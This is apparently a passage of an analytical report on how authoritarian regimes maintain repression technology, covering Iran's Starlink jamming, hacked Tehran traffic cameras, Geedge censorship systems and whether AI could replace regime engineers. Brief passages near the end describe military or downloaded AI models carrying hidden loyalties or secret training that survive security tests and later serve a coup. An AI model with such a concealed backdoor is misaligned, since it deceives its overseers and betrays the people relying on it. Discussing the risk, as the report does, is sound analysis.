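Iranian officials have since given conflicting accounts of how well the jamming worked. In October 2026 the head of the National Cyberspace Centre, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, called the January operation against Starlink completely successful, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that days earlier a deputy communications minister had said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. The deputy minister's remark is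 easier to believe, because a government that could reliably disable terminals would not need to consider cutting the electricity, which would not stop a terminal running on a battery anyway.

Shutdowns are still useful to the regime for now. It imposed another when war began at the end of February and kept it in place until 26 May. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka describe this shutdown, at 86 days, as Iran's longest on record. A newer service that connects ordinary mobile phones directly to satellites could make shutdowns less useful. Uren notes that many Iranians already own suitable phones, and that the service would be harder to jam and its users harder to find. But it normally depends on agreements with local operators, so SpaceX could not simply switch it on.

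The terminals could not help people already in custody. By November 2026, courts had sentenced to death at least 121 people arrested over the January protests, according to a rights group cited in *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026).

### Tehran's cameras

On 28 February 2026, Israeli and American air strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, at his compound in Tehran. Calcalist's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei* summarizes a Financial Times investigation, which reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras years earlier and that encrypted footage went to servers in Israel. One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked. Software combined such details into profiles of the guards, including their addresses, their working hours and the officials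 they protected.

The cameras Iran's government used to watch its own streets evidently helped a foreign air force find Khamenei, but they were one of hundreds of sources. Israel had also penetrated Iran's mobile networks, and an American human source confirmed that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead. The strike might well have succeeded without the cameras, and much of the account relies on unnamed officials who have reason to advertise Israel's abilities.

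The reports do not show that Iran had neglected its updates. Hackers can get into cameras through a flaw that the owner failed to patch, but also through a weak password, a bribed technician or a flaw that nobody else has discovered. Updates can also give hackers access. In 2020 Russian hackers reached several American government agencies by hiding malicious code in a routine update of SolarWinds network software. A system that no longer received updates would avoid that danger, but any flaw discovered later would never be fixed.

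The model of useful life also leaves out the harm that a system can do to its owner, because it tracks only how well the system does its job. That harm can rise sharply while effectiveness stays the same. The hacked cameras became more dangerous to the Iranian regime, but presumably let officials watch the streets as well as before. A regime that discovers such a breach may have to turn off a system that still works.

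Access of this kind loses value quickly once both sides know they are at war. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) reports that, according to Israeli sources, the feeds were less useful after the bombing started because people abandoned their routines and went to bunkers. About four hours into the attack, Iran cut the internet. Uren doubts that hacking was the only reason, since the regime also cuts it when it fears unrest, but he suggests that a very successful hacking campaign makes such drastic measures more likely.

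Dissidents do not always need a foreign state's help to attack the system. In August 2021 a group calling itself Edalat-e Ali released security camera footage from Tehran's Evin prison that showed guards beating prisoners. The group presented itself as Iranian dissidents, though outsiders could not establish who its members were or whether a government had helped them.

### How common foreign help is

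Researchers have counted foreign help to armed groups more thoroughly than help to unarmed ones. In *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (2001), Daniel Byman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, found that foreign states gave significant support to 44 of the 74 post-Cold War insurgencies they examined. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's External Support Dataset records weapons, money, training, intelligence and other help in armed conflicts from 1975 to 2017.

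The main source on unarmed movements is Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Foreign governments gave direct support to armed campaigns more often than to nonviolent ones. This support was associated with a better chance of success for armed campaigns, but not clearly for nonviolent ones, whose success depends mainly on how many people take part.

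In *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns* (2021), Chenoweth and Stephan studied uprisings since 2000. Movements whose activists had received training before protests peaked tended to attract more participants and win over more of the regime's supporters. Foreign help to armed groups in the same country tended to hurt the nonviolent movement. These findings don't establish cause and effect, because foreign governments choose whom to help and may back movements that already look likely to win, or step in only when a movement is desperate.

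Foreign help can also do harm by making a regime's propaganda more believable. Iran's foreign minister said the government cut the internet after discovering that orders were coming from outside the country. When the judiciary announced the hanging of three men over the protests in November, it accused them of working for Israel.

These studies measure whether campaigns win, not how quickly a regime's systems become outdated. The January protests count as a defeat, yet foreign engineers had apparently weakened a jamming system within two days. The datasets probably also miss much of the technical help. The United States can pay for a circumvention tool without choosing a movement to support, because anyone in any country can download it. An unarmed population can therefore benefit from foreign engineering even if no foreign state has taken an interest in its cause.

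The supply of that engineering is unreliable. In January 2025 President Trump paused most American foreign aid, and in March his administration cancelled the grant of the Open Technology Fund, a major funder of circumvention tools. The fund then sued. In September The Globe and Mail reported that the freeze on much of the American money for internet freedom had made things harder for free tools such as Psiphon and Tor. When developers lose their funding, their tools stop changing, and a censor's old detection rules keep working for longer. No one seems to have measured how much longer they worked in 2025. But the same administration bought nearly 7,000 Starlink terminals in the months before February 2026, so a regime may face a weak opponent one year and a strong one the next even if nothing changes among its own citizens.

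Starlink users also depend on a single company, SpaceX. It limited the Ukrainian army's ability to control attack drones through Starlink. It also disabled about 2,500 terminals near suspected scam compounds, but only after a US congressional committee announced an investigation. SpaceX could restrict or disable service in Iran if Washington and Tehran reached an agreement, or if Elon Musk, who controls the company, changed his mind.

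### Patrons on the other side

Foreign states also help regimes. Iran had previously deployed the Murmansk-BN, a Russian-made military jammer, according to The Washington Times. Uren thinks Iran may have used Russian equipment again in January. Militarnyi doubts that Russia's large anti-satellite systems reached Iran, because they are bulky and Iran's enemies could easily have found and destroyed them. Filterwatch saw similarities with Russia's jamming in Ukraine, but a regime can copy another's methods without importing its equipment.

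Commercial suppliers can be just as useful. Psiphon's McManamen told The Globe and Mail that a government that buys from Geedge does not have to develop censorship expertise itself. A patron can also weaken the opposition by withholding supplies, as China did to Myanmar's armed resistance by tightening controls on drone parts.

After Belarus's disputed election of August 2020, many employees of state television resigned or went on strike. Russian media workers took over some of their jobs, and President Alexander Lukashenko publicly acknowledged the help. Vladimir Putin also announced that he had formed a reserve of Russian police for Belarus, though he never sent it. The strikers had leverage because the station could not broadcast properly without them, but they lost much of it when Russia supplied people with the same skills.

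Foreign help meant for dissidents can also reach the government they oppose. Iran International's *Iran used Musk's Starlink to coordinate attacks on US forces* (November 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that Iran had used Starlink against the United States, whose government had been smuggling it into Iran.

When foreign states supply both sides, the pace of updating depends more on competition between those suppliers than on the skills of citizens or police. A regime may need frequent updates but get them from its patron, without many engineers of its own. This makes it dependent on the patron, which may have other priorities during the next uprising.

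### When a domestic opponent is as capable as an army

The earlier model can include foreign help. Suppose that citizens alone would halve a system's effectiveness in H₁ months, and that a foreign opponent with full access to it would do so in H₂ months. Let r be the share of the foreign opponent's countermeasures that can actually be used against the system. If the two sources of decay are independent, their rates add:

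1 / H = 1 / H₁ + r / H₂

H is the resulting half-life. With the invented half-lives used earlier, 24 months at home and 2 months in war, H depends heavily on r.

| Share of foreign countermeasures that take effect (r) | Half-life |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24 months |
| A tenth | 11 months |
| Half | 3.4 months |
| All | 1.8 months |

Even a tenth of a peer military's effort more than halves the system's half-life. But the domestic system decays as fast as a weapon at the front only if most of the foreign effort reaches it, which requires several conditions to hold at once.

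Anyone helping dissidents from abroad needs engineers who can respond within days and a reason to keep them working on the problem. SpaceX had both in January, partly because it had spent years countering Russian jamming and because the American government wanted it to succeed. A volunteer group with an expiring grant is far less able to meet these needs.

The results also have to reach the country without the regime's permission. Software updates could reach terminals already inside Iran within hours, but smugglers had to carry new terminals across the border. Hacking doesn't require delivering anything to citizens, so Israel could exploit the cameras even if no Iranian dissident knew about it. Distribution matters much more when a whole crowd needs the tool than when a few users are enough, as with videos of killings.

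Finally, the system has to rely on something outsiders can affect from a distance, such as a radio signal, a network connection or software, as cameras, filters and jammers do. Foreign engineers had no such way to stop the rifles that ended the January protests, which only a military attack could have done. If a regime replaced its gunmen with armed machines that need data links and software, it would no longer have to worry about gunmen refusing to shoot, but foreign engineers would have a way to interfere with the machines.

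## Whether a regime could dismiss its engineers sooner at home

A regime whose opponents get foreign engineering help needs engineers of its own, or a patron's, to keep up. But the number it needs depends on more than how often they have to update its systems. A few people might write a firewall's monthly updates, while a radar that gets new software every two years might occupy dozens. So even if systems used at home need fewer updates, a regime might still need the people who write them.

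### Frequent updates from a small team

Let u be the number of updates a system needs in a year, and w the months of one engineer's work that each update takes. The number of engineers needed is then:

N = u · w / 12

Suppose a firewall needs 12 updates a year and each takes 10 person-months of work. Keeping it updated requires 10 engineers. If a radar needs an update every two years and each takes 600 person-months, it requires 25. The radar is updated 24 times less often but requires two and a half times as many engineers.

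Fewer updates may not make a team much smaller either. It needs someone who understands the code, someone who understands the hardware and someone who understands the opponents' tools, plus a stand-in for each. If that makes six people, a firewall updated once a year still needs six, although the formula gives less than one.

The documented teams behind censorship systems are small. Wu reproduces a timeline from MESA, the state laboratory that works with Geedge. Seven people founded the team in January 2012, and 16 others listed in the timeline had joined by the end of 2016, when annual contracts exceeded 35 million, presumably in yuan. Many of these people and their students later wrote code for Geedge. The real team was probably larger, since such a timeline can omit students and support staff, and MESA was only one branch of the Great Firewall's development. The number of engineers at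 Geedge today does not seem to be public.

Automation helps a small team keep up with frequent changes. Lantern, which develops the circumvention tool that lost most of its Chinese users, has analysed the leaked Geedge files. It describes a program that automatically finds Psiphon's servers and adds their addresses to a live blocklist about once an hour. The list held more than 70,000 addresses.

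Myanmar has 33.4 million internet users, according to Justice For Myanmar. Geedge's paid support package included two on-site engineers, or one for every 16.7 million users. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens calculates the same kind of ratio for older security services and shows how many people they needed.

| Organisation | People per staff member |
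| --- | --- |
| North Korean internal security, including informants (2012) | 40 |
| East Germany's Stasi, officers only | 166 |
| Nazi Germany's Gestapo, about 1940 | 2,000 |
| Soviet internal security | 5,830 |
| Geedge's on-site engineers in Myanmar | 16.7 million internet users |

At the Stasi's ratio, Myanmar would need about 200,000 officers to watch its internet users. The comparison makes the firewall look more capable than it is, because it can't arrest or question anyone. Officials also run it from command centres in Yangon and Naypyidaw, and more Geedge staff work on it from China. But even if the total were 200 people, each would cover 167,000 users.

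No comparable figure seems to exist for the engineers who update Ukraine's drones and jammers. Kostiuk and colleagues describe work spread widely across the army and industry. Front-line units often came up with new equipment faster than the official buyers could respond, and volunteers wrote early versions of the battlefield software. Ukrainian officials said the country had around 500 drone manufacturers by 2025. If each had just two engineers working on updates, there would be 1,000 in total, but this number is a guess. It also covers engineers working on hundreds of products, whereas MESA's 23 people worked on part of one.

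A regime may need far fewer engineers at home than at war, even for work such as VPN detection, where it has to update its systems about as often. A national firewall can run the same software in every data centre, so one fix serves the whole country. Front-line units, by contrast, fly many models of drone with different radios, against jammers that vary from one sector to the next.

But if the home team is that small, the regime has little reason to dismiss it. If Russia paid 20 censorship engineers 50 million roubles a year each, the total would be a billion roubles, a twentieth of what it plans to spend each year on traffic filtering. A regime can also watch 20 people closely. However, 20 colleagues can agree to stop work more easily than 2,000 strangers, and losing two or three specialists would hurt a small team badly.

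### Engineers the regime keeps for other reasons

A state with capable foreign rivals has to employ engineers whatever happens at home. Russia could close its VPN-detection team and still have thousands of people who understand radio signals, image recognition and networks. If its firewall began to fail, Russia could reassign some of them to work on it.

Not all military engineers would be useful for domestic repression. Someone who trains models to recognise camouflaged vehicles could probably learn to train them to recognise masked faces, but a specialist in missile guidance may know nothing about VPN traffic. There is also less evidence of such sharing of engineers than one might expect. The clearest case is within censorship, where Geedge's engineering serves both China and foreign customers. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and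 colleagues (2026) recognised Geedge's engineering in the Great Firewall by quirks such as home-made random number generators. But this does not show that censors and weapons designers exchange staff.

Engineers whom a regime needs for war might use that leverage to bargain over repression. An engineer willing to work on air defence may refuse to help identify protesters, and dismissing that engineer would weaken the air defence. The regime's easiest answer is to give the domestic work to colleagues who don't object, if there are enough of them.

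Many small states without serious rivals buy their systems abroad and have few engineers to dismiss. The hypothesis would matter most for a regime that builds its own systems and has little fear of war. That group is smaller than the argument seems to require, since the regimes with the most capable engineers, such as China and Russia, also have powerful rivals.

### Why rulers distrust skilled subordinates

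Rulers do not always keep the experts they need. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge explains why some authoritarian armies fight badly by looking at how they promote officers, train troops, organise command and share information. A ruler who fears a coup tends to promote loyal officers over competent ones, restrict exercises, keep decisions at the top and stop officers from talking to each other. These measures make a coup harder, but they also make the army fight worse.

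Such rulers often do this even when a foreign enemy is dangerous. Talmadge (2016) argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that a coup can remove a leader almost at once, while protests, insurgencies and most wars leave some time to adapt. An officer skilled enough to win battles can also organise a conspiracy. James Quinlivan had argued the opposite, that regimes encourage technical skill because skilled officers understand how risky a coup is. Talmadge tests her theory on North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975, but describes the test as a plausibility check, so the disagreement remains open.

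Greitens (2016), in *A theory of coercive institutions and state violence*, finds that coups and popular uprisings call for different security services. Several rival agencies, recruited from a narrow group, protect a ruler against coups. A single agency that recruits widely is better at watching the population and notices sooner when the threat changes. A ruler can't have the full benefit of both, and Greitens argues that rulers choose according to the threat that seems greatest when they take power.

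Both scholars write about soldiers and secret police, so applying their work to engineers is an inference. Their work applies best to engineers who maintain armed machines. Programmers who decide whose orders an armed drone obeys might be able to seize the presidential palace, while a censor's programmers could let banned news through but could not stage a coup. Forethought describes how developers could build a hidden loyalty into military AI that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup.

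If that danger is real, a ruler has most to fear from the engineers who work on weapons, the systems that lose effectiveness fastest in war. He might dismiss these engineers first, or obstruct their work, even though he should keep them longest, judging by the decay rates. Engineers who work on censorship would be safer in their jobs because they are less dangerous to him, although the regime could probably do without them sooner.

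A ruler could also keep the engineers but divide them, giving each team one part of the system and forbidding the teams to discuss their work with each other. No single team could then easily sabotage the whole system. Updates would take longer, though, because a change to how a drone recognises targets may also require changes to another team's flight software. Talmadge expects strong single-party states to fear coups less, which would let a government like China's keep large, well-connected technical teams that a personal dictator might break up.

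### Getting the engineers back

Dismissal need not be permanent. Let R be the time a regime needs to hire new engineers, train them and get a working update out of them. If the system's useful life is T, the regime has to start rehiring no later than:

latest start = T − R

In the earlier table of invented figures, the slowly decaying home system lasts 76 months. If R is 18 months, the regime can wait 58 months before it starts to rehire. The fast-decaying wartime system lasts only 1.2 months, so its owner can't dismiss anyone. On these numbers the hypothesis holds easily.

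The calculation assumes the regime sees the decline coming. If a single countermeasure defeats the home system overnight, the regime has to do without it for the whole 18 months. Talmadge's point that protests leave time to adapt is true for generals, who can move troops within days, but not for a personnel department that has to find engineers. In Iran, eleven days passed between the first protests and the national blackout.

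There does not seem to be a documented case of a regime dismissing the engineers behind a system of repression and later trying to get them back. Iraq's army offers a distant parallel. Saddam Hussein had weakened it to protect himself, but it fought much better in the last years of the war with Iran. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats he faced, after which he altered promotions, training and command. Iraq lost the Faw peninsula in February 1986 and recaptured it in April 1988, so recovery took about two years even with the war going badly. Saddam also had an army full of officers to draw on, whereas dismissed engineers may have emigrated or found better jobs.

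Engineers can leave a country quickly. In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, Russia's digital minister, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left that year. He said most were still working for Russian companies from abroad, so emigration does not always end their employment. But a regime would find it harder to trust engineers with its firewall if they lived beyond the reach of its police.

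An organisation can lose technical knowledge without any dispute with its staff. In the 2000s the United States wanted to make more of a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed the programme and cost tens of millions of dollars. Software is easier to preserve than a manufacturing process because the code survives, but programmers rarely record in it why they rejected other solutions.

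### Hiring engineers abroad

A regime that distrusts its own engineers can pay for the work of engineers elsewhere. Geedge's customers, for instance, benefit from MESA's continuing research, according to Lantern's summary of a report by InterSecLab, a research group that studied the leak. According to another Lantern summary, Geedge's plans at a July 2024 meeting in Urumqi included giving foreign customers the anti-circumvention features it was developing for Xinjiang.

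The Geedge employees who update these systems from China have few ties to people in Myanmar or Pakistan, so they are less likely than local engineers to refuse out of sympathy with a crowd. This arrangement shifts most of the local engineers' leverage to Geedge and the Chinese government, which could end the updates as suddenly as Sandvine did in Belarus.

Some of the people who operate such a system may not know whom they depend on. In Pakistan, Geedge supplied a tool that links internet sessions to users' phone numbers. Lantern found that Geedge's training materials instructed staff to hide the company's name and internal addresses from the customer's trainees.

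Another drawback of sharing a contractor is that one leak can expose several customers. The 2025 leak gave outsiders code that several governments were using. An engineer could therefore harm a regime without organising a strike, by publishing the detection rules. This would help the developers of circumvention tools at once, and an engineer who had kept a copy could do it even after being dismissed.

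### When AI systems write the updates

AI systems could remove the need for most of these engineers, and they are already good at much of the work. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, by around September 2027.

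Failing half the time matters less when a computer can check the answer. With five independent attempts, a model that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in 97 per cent of cases. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may repeat the same mistake, but retries still help.

Some engineers have already used AI agents to do the work of whole teams. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. One engineer directed most of that work, with support from a team. He said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated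 that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

Rewriting a program is easier to check than most updates, since the new program should do what the old one did. A regime that dismissed its engineers would face a similar task when it had to understand and modify the code they left behind. AI would therefore shorten R, the time needed to recover, even if it could not yet invent a good response to every new countermeasure.

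Detecting VPNs also suits AI fairly well. A censor can run the latest VPN app through a test copy of the firewall, see whether the firewall recognises it, and let a model adjust the rules until it does. The model also has to avoid blocking ordinary traffic, which a test can measure. A weapon is harder to update this way, because a realistic test needs hardware, a firing range and a good guess at what the enemy's jammers will do. AI could therefore replace engineers sooner in censorship than in war, which would favour the hypothesis for a reason other than slow decay.

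Models are weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Recognising that blank sheets of paper have become a protest, or predicting which of fifty new apps will matter next month, is closer to these tasks than to rewriting a program. A regime might therefore keep a few analysts after dismissing its programmers.

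The regime's opponents can use the same models. The developers of a circumvention tool can let AI agents try one disguise after another against a working copy of Geedge's firewall, which Ablove and colleagues have shown how to build. Foreign intelligence agencies can use agents to look for flaws in cameras, and rival armies can use them to reprogram drones. Suppose that AI makes countermeasures arrive a times as fast and divides the work in each update by b. The number of engineers needed becomes:

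new N = N · a / b

| Pace of countermeasures (a) | Reduction in work per update (b) | Engineers needed, compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 10 times | 10% |
| 4 times as fast | 10 times | 40% |
| 4 times as fast | 2 times | 200% |

Nobody has measured either number for censorship or weapons. The rewrites suggest that b can be large for some jobs, but gains across a whole organisation may be smaller. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, which uses its own models heavily.

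A regime that stopped updating its systems altogether would be worse off than before AI. If countermeasures came four times as fast, the 76 months of useful life in the invented example would shrink to 19. AI may let a regime keep its systems current with far fewer people, but also make it more dangerous to stop updating them. The effect should be greatest for software such as filters and smallest for mines, tear gas and other equipment that people have to defeat physically.

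A regime that uses AI to update its systems also depends on the model's supplier. A company that sells access over the internet can refuse certain requests or close the account. Forethought recommends that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups. A regime can avoid being cut off by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but that model will fall behind the newer ones its opponents use, and its developers may have secretly trained it to serve someone else.

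Somebody also has to check what the AI writes. Sumner's project still needed an engineer who understood the program well enough to supervise. If a regime kept only one such engineer, nobody else could tell whether an update worked as promised, or whether the engineer had left a backdoor for the regime's enemies.
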